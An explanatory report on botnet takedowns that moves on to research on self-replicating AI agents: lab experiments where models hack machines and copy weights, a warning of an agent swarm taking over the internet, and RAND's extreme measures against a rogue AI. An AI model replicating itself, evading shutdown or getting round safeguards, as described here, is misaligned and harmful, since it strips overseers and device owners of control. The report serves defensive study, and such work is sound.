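### GameOver Zeus and its three layers

The GameOver Zeus botnet stole banking passwords. Researchers estimated that it infected between 500,000 and a million computers, and the FBI estimated the losses at more than $100 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*.

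Each infected computer in the botnet kept a list of others and exchanged updates with them, so police could not disable the botnet by seizing a single command server. A few of the computers relayed orders from the criminals and stolen data back to them. If this network failed, the computers looked for instructions at 1,000 domain names that they generated each week.

Earlier attempts to take over the botnet had failed. Someone who helped plan the 2014 operation told the security news site Krebs on Security (2014) that the defenders in the first attempt did not know about the relays, so the criminals could still reach the infected computers. By 2014, the defenders had studied the botnet for two and a half years.

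The takeover began on Friday 30 May 2014, according to Shadowserver, and the US government announced it the following Monday. Sandee, Werner and Peterson (2015), in *Gameover Zeus*, describe how the defenders dealt with all three layers:

- They replaced the entries in the infected computers' lists with the addresses of sinkholes, so the computers could no longer pass updates to one another.
- They put sinkholes on the computers' lists of relays too. A computer would switch to a new relay only if its current one stopped responding, so the defenders needed internet providers to help make that happen.
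- They calculated the reserve domain names in advance and had registries point them to a server of their own.

The court order required registries to redirect the reserve names. It also required internet providers to block connections to the names ending in .ru, because an American court has little power over a Russian registry.

Police from 11 other countries took part, along with more than a dozen companies and research groups. The criminals did not fight back, which surprised the planners. In July, *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* reported that all or nearly all of the active infected computers now communicated only with the substitute server. Owners and internet providers had reduced the number of infected computers by 31 per cent. This was much faster than the clean-up of Conficker, perhaps because owners have a stronger reason to act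 when malware is emptying bank accounts.

A new version of GameOver Zeus appeared in spam emails on 10 July, about six weeks after the takeover. Sophos reports that it no longer relied on the network of infected computers and instead used command servers, which it found through a new set of domain names. The defenders still controlled the original botnet, so whoever released the new version had to start infecting computers again. Help Net Security's *New Gameover Zeus variant steadily rebuilds downed botnet* describes a steady rise in infections with the new version in the second half of July.

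The Department of Justice charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with running the botnet. In 2017, Newser reported that Bogachev was still free.

### Emotet and the file sent by police

Emotet began in 2014 as malware and grew into a service that installed other criminals' malware on the computers it infected. The US Department of Justice estimated that Emotet infected more than 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021. It ran on several hundred servers, according to OCCRP's *Europol* (2021).

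In the last week of January 2021, investigators in eight countries took control of the Emotet botnet's servers. They had spent two years preparing the takedown, as DW reported in *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021). Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) lists the countries as the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine.

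Police used Emotet's servers to redirect the infected computers to police machines, and sent those computers a file that disconnected them from the botnet. The file was set to remove Emotet on 25 April. It did not remove other malware that Emotet had installed, as the Department of Justice acknowledged in a statement quoted in ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET*, so a computer could still be unsafe after Emotet was removed.

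To prevent Emotet from recovering, the investigators found and took all the operators' backups. A researcher who was involved expected this to make it very hard for Emotet to come back. Ukrainian police raided a home and identified two Ukrainians who had taken part in Emotet.

Emotet returned in November 2021, less than ten months after the takedown, when the TrickBot botnet began installing a new version of Emotet on computers TrickBot already controlled. The police had taken the servers, the backups and the infected computers, but someone who could rebuild Emotet was still free and had criminal partners willing to help.

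### The KV botnet and remote removal

The KV botnet consisted of hundreds of routers, the boxes that connect homes and small offices to the internet. Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers, routed its attacks on American infrastructure through them so that the traffic appeared to come from ordinary American addresses. Most of the routers were old Cisco and Netgear models whose makers no longer issued security updates, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

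The FBI removed the KV botnet's malware from infected routers without waiting for their owners to act. The Record's *US confirms takedown of China-run botnet targeting home and office routers* (2024) reports that the FBI obtained a court order in December 2023. Candid.Technology's *US authorities removed the Chinese KV botnet from SOHO routers* reports that it applied on 9 January 2024 for a warrant to identify infected routers in the United States. Agents then sent commands that deleted the malware and blocked the routers from communicating with the devices that controlled the botnet. The government announced the operation on 31 January.

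The protection was temporary. Restarting a router removed the block and made the router vulnerable again, because the original flaw was still there. SecureWorld (2024) reports that the Department of Justice strongly advised owners to replace old routers. In November 2024, the security company SecurityScorecard reported that Volt Typhoon was rebuilding its botnet from similar old routers. The US government has not announced any arrests.

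In September 2024, the FBI used a court-authorised operation to disrupt a botnet of more than 200,000 devices, including routers, cameras and video recorders, that hackers working for a Beijing company had infected. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China* reports that the hackers tried to stop the operation and failed.

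### BADBOX and TV boxes infected before sale

BADBOX 2.0 infected more than 10 million devices, mainly cheap TV boxes and other gadgets running an open-source version of Android. Criminals installed the malware on many of them before they were sold, and others became infected when their owners installed apps from unofficial stores. The botnet's operators used the devices for advertising fraud and sold access to the owners' internet connections, which made the buyers' traffic appear to come from the owners' homes.

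After defenders disrupted the original BADBOX botnet in 2023, its operators changed their targets and tactics (Claremont Graduate University, 2025). The German government seized and sinkholed BADBOX command servers in December 2024, according to Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre. In March 2025, the security company HUMAN disclosed the botnet's successor, BADBOX 2.0, which it had investigated with Google, Trend Micro and Shadowserver.

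Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) announced a lawsuit in New York that July. *Google Sues Operators Behind BadBox 2.0 Botnet Infecting 10 Million Android Devices* (Apostol, 2025) reports that the suit had begun in May and sought to block the command servers and take over domain names. Shadowserver eventually redirected nearly 3 million devices, less than a third of the botnet, to its sinkhole.

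In January 2026, the FBI and Google were still looking for the operators of the BADBOX 2.0 botnet. A rival group may already have found them. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the people behind Kimwolf, a botnet of more than 2 million devices, shared a screenshot suggesting that they had broken into BADBOX 2.0's control panel.

By November 2026, BADBOX had returned again. CyberSec24's *BADBOX Malware Returns on Cheap Android Streaming Devices* (2026) reports that BADBOX 3.0 generated about 40 billion fraudulent ad requests a day at its peak, and that HUMAN called it the largest documented operation of its kind by that measure. The botnet also rents out its victims' home internet connections, as Zorz (2026) describes in *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet*.

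The Kimwolf botnet has been just as persistent. Police seized its servers in March 2026 and made an arrest in May. But *Boîtiers Android TV : Kimwolf renaît avec une méthode d'attaque inédite* (Bada, 2026) reports that a new version had been running since February. The new version looked up its servers' addresses on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single company or registry can edit, so seizing servers and domain names was no longer enough to stop it.

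In the autumn of 2026, Google acted against the Chinese manufacturer Videostrong over XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes (Krebs, 2026, *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*). Google concluded that Videostrong had installed the malware itself and sold access to criminals. Google took legal action to take down the domain names and servers that controlled the boxes. People involved in the operation expect it to also cut the botnet off from more than 10 million other infected devices, including karaoke machines.

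Owners of the TV boxes could do little themselves. If they uninstalled the malware, the box reinstalled it at the next restart, according to IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026). Google has banned Videostrong from making certified Android devices, which should prevent more new infections than seizing more domain names would. But the ban doesn't cover boxes that other companies make without Google's certification, like those in BADBOX 2.0.

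In *Is Your Android TV Streaming Box Part of a Botnet?*, Krebs (2025) found Superbox streaming boxes on sale at Walmart and Best Buy for around $400. Security experts warn that these boxes require software that routes other people's internet traffic through the buyer's connection.

### The right to change someone else's device

An infected device contacts a sinkhole by itself, so defenders only need authority over the domain name or server it tries to reach. The sinkhole doesn't change anything on the device. In the GameOver Zeus case, the Department of Justice stressed that the FBI did not look at the content of any victim's computer.

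To delete malware from a router, the FBI has to send commands to a machine that belongs to someone else. This could be a crime if a private researcher did it without permission, even if the result was helpful, but a warrant makes it lawful for the FBI. American judges could once authorise most searches only in their own districts, which was impractical for a botnet spread across the country. Since December 2016, a court rule called Rule 41 has allowed a single judge to authorise remote searches of hijacked computers in five or more districts.

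The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the change before it took effect, partly because the government would be searching the computers of crime victims. The owners usually learn about the search only afterwards. The government can reply that asking owners first would warn the botnet's operators, and that many owners would never answer. Conficker supports the second point, since nearly a million computers were still infected after years of warnings.

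Sending commands to infected routers can also cause damage, because a command that works on one router may break another, and the FBI can't know what every router is connected to. Before the KV operation, the FBI tested its commands on the relevant Cisco and Netgear models, which was feasible because most of the botnet consisted of a few models. Testing would be much harder with 200,000 devices of many kinds.

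Seizing domain names and servers can also cause harm. In *Game over for GameOver Zeus botnet?*, Grooten (2014) complains that earlier takedowns were so broad that they disabled sinkholes run by security researchers, cutting off some of the researchers' information about infected computers.

Others are uneasy about companies leading takedowns. Schneier on Security's *Google Sues the Badbox Botnet Operators* (2025) describes Google as filling a gap left by governments. A judge still has to approve the company's requests, but the company chooses which botnets to pursue, and advertising fraud costs Google money. A botnet that harmed only hospitals might have to wait for a government to act.

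The case for remote removal is strongest when the malware is dangerous, the commands are narrow and the owners are unlikely to act. The KV operation met all three conditions. Even so, it would be better if the government told owners promptly and published how many devices it changed and how many stopped working.

### Why botnets come back

| Botnet | Did it have a centre? | Did defenders clean the devices? | Did police arrest the operators? | Did it return? |
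|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | No fixed server; a new list of domain names each day | No, they left it to owners | Several people linked to the fake antivirus scheme | No, but nearly a million machines stayed infected |
| GameOver Zeus | No | No, but owners and providers cut infections by 31% | No; one man charged | New version after about six weeks |
| Emotet | Yes, several hundred servers | Yes, but only of Emotet | Police identified two suspects | Yes, after less than ten months |
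| KV botnet | Yes, a set of controlling devices | Yes, in the United States | None announced | Rebuilding reported about ten months after the announcement |
| BADBOX 2.0 | Yes, command servers | Mostly not; defenders redirected some traffic | None known | Yes, as BADBOX 3.0 by November 2026 |

Botnets with central servers were easier to attack, but their takedowns did not necessarily last longer. Emotet came back even though police had controlled all its main servers. GameOver Zeus had no central servers and took years to study, yet its operators had to abandon the original network and start again.

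Cleaning the devices did not stop botnets from returning either. Emotet and the KV botnet both came back after police removed the malware, because the operators could infect other machines or reinfect the same ones. Cleaning still helped the owners and kept the operators from simply reconnecting to the devices they had lost.

The table provides less evidence about the effect of arrests, because police are not known to have caught the leaders of any of these botnets. It is consistent with the common view that botnets return because their operators are free to rebuild them. But Conficker's author was apparently also free and gave up anyway, for unknown reasons. The arrest in the Kimwolf case didn't stop the botnet, though police may not have caught everyone who ran it.

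A takedown can be worth the effort even if the botnet returns. The GameOver Zeus operation also disabled Cryptolocker, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. New Cryptolocker infections fell from 8,000 a day to almost none, according to figures from the security company Heimdal that Grooten cites. Operators who have to rebuild lose months of income, and victims who are told to change passwords and replace old routers have time to do so.

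## Agents that copy themselves from machine to machine

Botnets often come back because the people who built them are free to build another. A self-replicating agent, which sets up working copies of itself on other machines, might rebuild without their help. Ordinary worms such as Conficker also copy themselves, but they only follow steps that a programmer wrote in advance, while an agent could change its approach when it reaches an unfamiliar kind of machine.

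Several teams got agents to copy themselves in laboratories in 2026. How hard it would be to stop such an agent depends first on what it copies.

### Copying the instructions or the whole model

The simpler kind of replicator copies only its harness and instructions, and every copy keeps using a model that someone else runs. In the open-source agent OpenClaw, the text files that distinguish one agent from another take up about 50 kilobytes. That is smaller than most photographs, so the transfer would probably go unnoticed.

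Such an agent spreads easily but depends on services and machines that other people control. If all the copies use one account, the model provider can stop them all by closing it. If they use many accounts or stolen keys, the provider has to find each one. The copies also need servers. Unless they steal these or find free ones, they have to pay for them, and a bank or payment company can freeze their money. If a provider cuts an agent off, the agent could look for an open-weight model on somebody's exposed server, as the agent that Symantec caught was instructed to do, but the server's owner could then cut it off too.

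The second kind also copies the model weights. Each copy can then run without a model provider, so there is no provider account to close. But the weights are large. A model with 9 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, takes up about 18 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter. Compression can reduce this to roughly a quarter, which is still tens of thousands of times the size of OpenClaw's text files. The receiving machine must also be powerful enough to run the model.

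| Who could act | Agent that copies only its instructions | Agent that copies model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Refuse requests, close the accounts that the copies use | Nothing, once a copy runs its own model |
| Compute provider | Suspend the rented server that runs the harness | Suspend the server, if the copy is on a rented one |
| Bank or payment company | Freeze the money for servers and model access | Little, if the copies live on hijacked machines |
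| Network operator | Disconnect the machine, if someone identifies it | The same, with large file transfers as a clue |
| Owner of the machine | Switch it off or wipe it | Switch it off or wipe it |

The first kind will probably become a nuisance sooner, because current models can easily copy a few text files. Its most likely harms are familiar ones, such as scams, spam and computing bills run up on other people's accounts. It could also get better at spreading without anyone planning this, because copies can edit their own instructions and the versions that spread fastest would become the most common.

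### Palisade's copies and the 81 per cent

In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on 86 tasks that an agent would need to do to copy itself, such as obtaining money and computers, copying its weights and staying on those computers for a long time. They concluded that none of the models was a credible threat yet, but that the models succeeded at many of the tasks and were improving quickly.

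A year later, Palisade Research combined these steps. Its agents broke into a computer on a test network, copied a model and a harness to it, and started a working copy, which went on to attack the next computer. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) reports that this was said to be the first known demonstration of its kind. The success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent in one year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

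The 81 per cent success rate was for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which copied the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, rather than its own. Opus's weights stayed with Anthropic, so the company could have stopped the parent agent but not the Qwen copies. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33 per cent of attempts at the same task.

Qwen models that copied themselves succeeded less often. The larger one succeeded in 6 to 19 per cent of attempts, depending on the target, and a newer, smaller one reached 33 per cent while running on a single data-centre chip. These rates are more relevant to a replicator that has to survive without a commercial model, and a one-in-three chance may be enough if it can keep trying.

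The targets were also easy. The website Live in the Future points out that each had a chip able to run the model and a weakness that a competent administrator would have fixed. The agents had explicit orders to replicate, and their harness approved every command automatically. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, also criticised the targets as soft. Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* expected that the models' size and the suspicious traffic they cause would limit how far such an agent could spread.

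Palisade therefore showed that current models can perform the whole sequence, which had been in doubt. Its success rates can't be assumed to hold on a well-run company network, where an agent would first have to find a machine with both a security weakness and a suitable chip.

### The Toronto worm

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, mostly from the University of Toronto, tested a worm on a larger and more varied network. They built an imitation company with 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices. They released the worm from one machine, left it alone for seven days, and repeated this 15 times.

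The worm ran on an unmodified open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on a single data-centre chip. Only five of the 33 machines were set up as having such a chip, and the worm could start a new copy of the model on any of these it took over. Copies of the worm on weaker machines sent their queries to a model on a stronger one, so the worm could also use machines that could not run the model themselves.

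On average, it gained full control of 23 machines and put working copies on 20 of them, or 62 per cent of the network. It took about five days to reach half the network. Of 954 attempts to take over a machine, 306 produced a working copy, a little under a third. Most of the failures came from faulty code rather than a bad plan. When one copy failed, another would try the same machine later and often succeed.

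Three of the machines had flaws that became public only in 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm could read public notices about new flaws, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on these machines. So defenders can't assume that a model is unable to exploit flaws published after its training.

Several conditions helped the worm spread. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, and every machine could reach every other, which Guan and colleagues call the worst case. The network had no antivirus software, no active firewall and nobody monitoring it. The researchers also wrote the software that made the copies, because the model kept making mistakes when it tried to do this alone.

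The worm may also have spread faster in these tests than it would in practice. To run several networks at once, the researchers had all the worm's copies share a pool of chips outside the networks, so the main runs did not test whether the worm could set up its own model. In a separate test, it did so in 22 of 32 attempts. The researchers warn that a worm starting with only one capable machine could spread more slowly.

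One condition, by contrast, made the worm easier to detect. The researchers left out anything that would help it hide, so it produced regular, recognisable traffic and reused the same stolen passwords. A security team could have looked for either. Guan and colleagues expect a real attacker to try to hide the worm, and they withheld technical details from the published paper to avoid helping attackers.

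### Anthropic's television boxes

Both experiments used powerful chips. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published on 12 October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic asked whether a replicator could instead use cheap household devices, which are far more numerous.

The researchers first checked whether the hardware could run a model at all. They bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and divided Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model with 26 billion parameters, among them (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). No box had enough memory for the whole model, but together the boxes could run it. They produced less than half a token per second (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*). At that speed, a message of 400 tokens, or about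 300 words, takes more than 13 minutes.

In one test of copying, a model with 9 billion parameters got another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In another, the researchers placed a worm on one of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face had used to investigate its intrusion, reached all eight in four out of five trials. The smaller open-weight models managed many of the steps, but none completed the whole sequence.

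Small models improved when they could leave notes for later copies. Nolan reports that their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. Advice from Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, made no measurable difference, according to *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), a summary by the security company Red Code.

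Zhou and Freeman forecast that if small models keep improving at their past rate, those with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026. They add that small replicators "may be possible soon after". The year-end date is for passing a simplified test, though some summaries imply it is for a working replicator on real devices. Anthropic is not known to have revised the forecast since.

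Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, sharply criticized the experiment. According to Nolan, he objected that the researchers' own software started the agents, that the agents were told to spread, and that the target machines did not require a password. Kurtzer wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still had not demonstrated its headline claim.

Kurtzer is right that nobody has shown a small model doing the whole job. Red Code also reports that the agents installed Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model than GLM-5.2, so even the most successful agent in the test was not copying itself. The complaint about passwords is less persuasive, because Kimwolf's operators had already taken over huge numbers of TV boxes, and getting into them is evidently not the difficult part.

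### No confirmed case outside a laboratory

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have confirmed an AI-run replicator outside a laboratory. Red Code says that Anthropic's research did not show one operating in the wild, and the Palisade and Toronto agents never left their test networks.

Some real incidents partly resembled this kind of self-copying. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked on other people's machines, but their model stayed on OpenAI's computers. The agent that Symantec caught had orders to take over new targets, but those orders came from people.

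The lack of a confirmed case is only moderately reassuring, because two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing before Anthropic told them, and few people inspect their television boxes. A replicator could go unnoticed for some time if it spread to a few hundred devices and did little else, but it would probably be found fairly quickly if it spread to millions or stole from the owners.

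### How a replicator differs from a botnet

In most of the takedowns described above, defenders took over whatever the infected devices contacted for orders. An agent that carries its own model doesn't need orders, so a sinkhole would have nothing to intercept, and seizing a server would remove only the copy on it.

The GameOver Zeus botnet had no central server, and in February 2026 Kimwolf's operators began to hide their control servers inside I2P, an anonymous communications network (Krebs on Security, 2026). But the devices in both botnets still depended on instructions from people, whereas a replicating agent might keep running even if it lost contact with everyone, including its maker.

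Such a worm may still have weak points. Guan and colleagues correctly argue that removing any single machine would not halt their worm, but the copies on weak machines could do nothing without a model on a stronger one, and the network had only five strong machines. A model divided among 15 TV boxes presumably stops if a few of the boxes go offline, at least until the others can replace them. Defenders who could find the machines that run the model would therefore not have to clean every infected device at once.

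Second, defenders can no longer count on a worm using the same flaw on every machine. Unlike Conficker, the Toronto worm looked for whatever flaw each machine had, so no single fix would have stopped it. Fixing flaws still helps, because each fix closes a way in. Guan and colleagues also recommend dividing a network so that a hijacked machine can reach only a few others, which helps even when defenders don't know the flaw in advance.

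If a criminal releases a replicator, police can look for the criminal, but an arrest would not stop the copies already running. If an agent started replicating without instructions, there may be nobody to arrest. Police could look for whoever was responsible for the first copy, and that person might well help, but could have no more control over the later copies than anyone else.

This makes an incomplete clean-up more serious. Conficker's leftover infections mattered less than they might have because nobody was using them. But any working copy of a replicating agent could start the spread again, just as a botnet operator could if the police failed to catch them.

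Defenders' best remaining advantages come from the size of the model. Stanciuc reports that a spreading model would send large files between devices that don't normally communicate, and that internet providers could detect these transfers and quarantine the infected customers. Size alone would not be enough to identify them, since a television receives gigabytes when someone streams a film, but it would be much more unusual for a television to send gigabytes to a stranger's television. The agent could avoid transfers between devices by downloading the weights from a public site, but then the site's owner could see the downloads and refuse them.

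Quarantine would need more commitment from internet providers than they showed in dealing with Conficker. It would also cut off people who have done nothing wrong, so a provider would want to be sure that a machine was infected before disconnecting it.

Running a model also strains a small device. Red Code suggests watching for consumer devices that stay under heavy load for hours, but someone has to be able to see that load. Companies can monitor their own servers, but hardly anyone monitors a TV box, and its owner may only notice that films have started to stutter.

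The load also limits what the replicator can do. According to Stanciuc, a network as large as Kimwolf would have only about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The Toronto worm's model needed one chip of an earlier generation, so two million hijacked boxes would have about the computing power of a few dozen machines like the ones that ran it. Such a network could be a serious nuisance, for example by flooding websites with traffic as ordinary botnets do, but it would be poorly suited to running many capable agents.

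Finally, replicators are slow. Red Code reports Anthropic's estimates that preparing household devices would take 28 to 51 hours for the 9-billion-parameter model and 71 to 150 hours for the 26-billion-parameter one. The WannaCry worm of 2017, which ran fixed code, reached hundreds of thousands of systems within days. The Toronto worm took about five days to spread to half of a 33-machine network because it called its model hundreds of times for each target. Guan and colleagues expect this delay to shrink as chips and models improve.

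Whether these agents would spread slowly enough to be stopped depends on how quickly defenders act. Zhou and Freeman estimate that the number of infected devices would double within days. The Conficker defenders met six days after the first request for help, the FBI's operation against the KV botnet took at least a month from its first court order to the announcement, and investigators spent two years preparing to take down Emotet.

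### Dario Amodei's warning and the replies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) collected reactions from people in the security industry, many of whom did not believe the warning.

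Amodei gave few specifics about his prediction. Sabin thinks he extrapolated it from METR and Redwood's study of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and notes that those agents ran with their safety classifiers turned off.

At least part of the warning is plausible. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's work on threats, told Axios that several hackers moved to open-weight models after running into Claude's safeguards. Researchers at the company Calif built a worm with help from AI models that could take over people's accounts on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, and spread to their contacts without anyone clicking on anything. The worm was malware that people wrote with AI's help, not an agent replicating by itself, but it suggests that fast worms are getting easier to build.

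Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel argued that a swarm would only need to break into a few widely used software suppliers to have effects around the world. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti argued that thousands of agents could cause serious disruption even if their decisions were merely good enough. The Toronto results support Nelson's argument, since that worm failed in two of every three attempts and still took over most of the network.

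The most substantial reply came from Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. He told Sabin that a swarm of agents would be constrained in a way botnets never have been. An ordinary botnet costs its operators little to keep running, but a swarm needs models and computing power. The provider of a commercial model can watch the swarm and cut it off, and attackers who use an open-weight model instead have to pay for the computing.

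Anthropic's bans and OpenAI's shutdown support the first half of this argument. The second half rests on the assumption that attackers pay for their computers. Guan and colleagues built their worm to run on hijacked machines so that each new infection would cost the attacker nothing. The limit Lee describes still applies to such a worm, but it comes from scarcity rather than cost. Good chips are rare outside data centres and companies, their owners have reason to notice when someone else is using them, and the cheap devices that nobody watches are very slow.

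Other critics thought the scale was implausible. Numa Dhamani of iVerify, which makes security software for phones, said that taking over the whole internet would be expensive and nearly impossible because it consists of many separate networks that use different technology. She also asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that Amodei had not shown how the concept would become reality.

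Dhamani's question is a good one because the warning combines claims that don't depend on each other. Persistence is the most plausible. Anthropic's own research, published a month later, concluded that a replicator on household devices would be hard to shut down. The same research is evidence against control of "the entire internet", because the agent it describes was slow, ran on weak hardware and succeeded only in a simplified test.

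The damage is harder to judge, because a worm can be costly without spreading everywhere. NotPetya, an ordinary worm with a fixed set of attacks, caused more than $10 billion in damage in 2017, months after a fix was available for the best-known flaw it exploited. Madduluri's "many billions" therefore has a precedent that didn't involve AI. Amodei's hundreds of billions would require something more than ten times as destructive as NotPetya.

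## Shutting down chips or parts of the internet

If a self-replicating agent spread faster than defenders could clean the machines it runs on, governments might consider disabling something that every copy needs, such as chips, electricity or the network. Everyone else who relies on it would lose it too. No government is known to have done this to stop an AI agent, though some have shut down their national internet for other reasons.

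Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, assessed the most extreme measures in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). Vermeer assumes that the AI is spreading around the world and that a catastrophe is imminent. The paper covers only measures with global reach that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice. It leaves out local steps that a government would probably try first, such as cutting power to particular data centres.

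| Measure | What it would disable | Who could order it | How fast it would work | What else it would break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Electronics and power lines below each explosion | The United States, in principle | At once below each explosion, with pauses between explosions | Power grids and communications; it could start a nuclear war |
| Withdrawing internet routes | Traffic between most networks | Governments with power over the largest network companies, many of them outside the US | Quickly, if nearly all the companies acted together | Payments, emergency services, industrial systems |
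| Shutting down the domain name system | Looking up a site by its name | 12 organisations, nine of them American | About a day | Most websites and online services |
| Disconnecting cables and exchanges | The busiest connections | Governments and companies in many countries | Slowly, with thousands of people at hundreds of sites | International communications |
| National shutdown | Traffic across one country's border | A government that controls the connections | About two hours in Iran in January 2026 | Trade, jobs, sometimes phone calls |
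| Software that hunts the agent | The agent's copies or their computing power | Whoever builds it | Unknown | Possibly the machines it enters |
| Chip licences | Data-centre chips with a built-in check | The chipmaker or a regulator | When the current licence expires | Other work on the same chips |

### A nuclear electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear explosion in space produces an electromagnetic pulse that causes voltage surges in wires and circuits on the ground. At full strength, the pulse could induce about 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, enough to destroy small components connected to it.

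The pulse is that strong only over a fairly small area. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States at three-quarters of full strength or more would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The atmosphere would have to recover before each new explosion, and nobody knows how long that would take.

Buildings also weaken the pulse. Windowless metal walls reduce it about tenfold, and large data centres, which would be the main targets, may be well shielded. Vermeer sees no practical way to learn how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

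The power grid is probably more vulnerable than the computers. Knocking it out could cut off the AI's electricity, but people need electricity too, and they would be worse off than before if the AI recovered from backups. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the nuclear explosions for the start of an attack and retaliate. Vermeer doubts that all the conditions for success could be met, and points out that a government that knew which data centres to target could simply cut their power.

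### Turning off the global internet

An internet shutdown is meant to stop copies of an agent from spreading further or working together. Networks route traffic by announcing to each other which addresses they can reach, so one option is for the companies that run the largest networks to withdraw their announcements together, which would make most of the internet unreachable. But Vermeer expects most of these companies to be outside the United States, where the US government can't simply order them to act. Automatic systems might also reverse the changes, and a capable agent might find routes through smaller networks.

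The domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses, looks easier to shut down, but doing so might hurt people more than a rogue agent. Domain names exist mainly for people's convenience, and an agent could store the numerical addresses it needs. Twelve organisations run the root servers at the top of the system. Nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Even if all 12 switched off their servers, most lookups would keep working for about a day because other computers keep copies of recent answers.

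Engineers could instead physically disconnect cables. Vermeer counts more than 1,000 exchanges where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would still carry some. Slower connections would hinder an agent that has to copy many gigabytes of model weights, but would have little effect on one that copies only a few text files.

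Even a complete internet shutdown would leave existing copies of an agent running wherever they could run the model locally, and defenders would have to find them without using the internet. Agents that rely on a remote model provider would stop, but the provider could stop them itself with far less damage.

### What happened when Iran disconnected

Iran shut down its internet twice in 2026. The first shutdown began on 8 January, during protests. The second began on 28 February, after American and Israeli strikes, and lasted until 26 May.

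Iran is unusually well placed to shut down its internet because nearly all its international traffic passes through a state company called TIC. In January, the country brought traffic almost to a standstill in a little over two hours, according to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026). *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) reports that at the lowest point of the second shutdown, scans from outside the country found only 10,000 to 11,000 Iranian computers, about 1 per cent of the usual number.

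TIC discarded traffic at the border, so it did not need to withdraw most of Iran's routes. Most Iranian networks still appeared in the world's routing records. Some networks listed as Iranian stayed connected throughout because they reached the internet through foreign companies.

The internet monitoring group NetBlocks estimated the direct cost of the second shutdown at about $3.3 billion over 88 days, or $37 million a day, according to Independent Persian. A member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce thought indirect losses were probably twice the direct ones (OPB, *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions*, 2026). About 10 million Iranians have jobs that depend on the internet. When access began to return on 26 May, traffic reached only 40 per cent of that year's peak, according to Cloudflare (2026).

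A shutdown like this would cut off agents inside the country from models hosted abroad. But Iran has a domestic network, which keeps government and essential services connected when international connections are cut. A copy with its own model could keep running and spread through that network. In January, the authorities initially cut the domestic network as well, and even landline calls worked only intermittently. Cutting both networks would restrict an agent more, but would also make it much harder for defenders to work together. Any copy they missed could resume spreading abroad when international connections were restored.

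Satellite internet makes a national shutdown harder. In September 2026, an Iranian deputy minister said that if the satellite service Starlink became widespread, the government would have to cut off the country's electricity in a crisis instead of the internet, according to Digital Impact Lab's *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (2026).

### Software that hunts the agent

Vermeer's remaining option is to release specialised AI software against the rogue AI. One version, "digital vermin", would copy itself onto the machines running the rogue AI and use up their computing power. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would find and delete the rogue AI's copies.

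Police did a simple version of this when they removed Emotet, but the infected computers were already controlled by servers the police had seized. A hunter would have to break into machines on its own, including many whose owners had not consented.

Vermeer considers this approach more likely to work than the others, but highly speculative. A hunter would need enough independence to beat an adaptable opponent, which could make it hard to control. Digital vermin could have a built-in off switch, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. The defenders' main advantage is that they could run a hunter on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have only the computers it could hijack.

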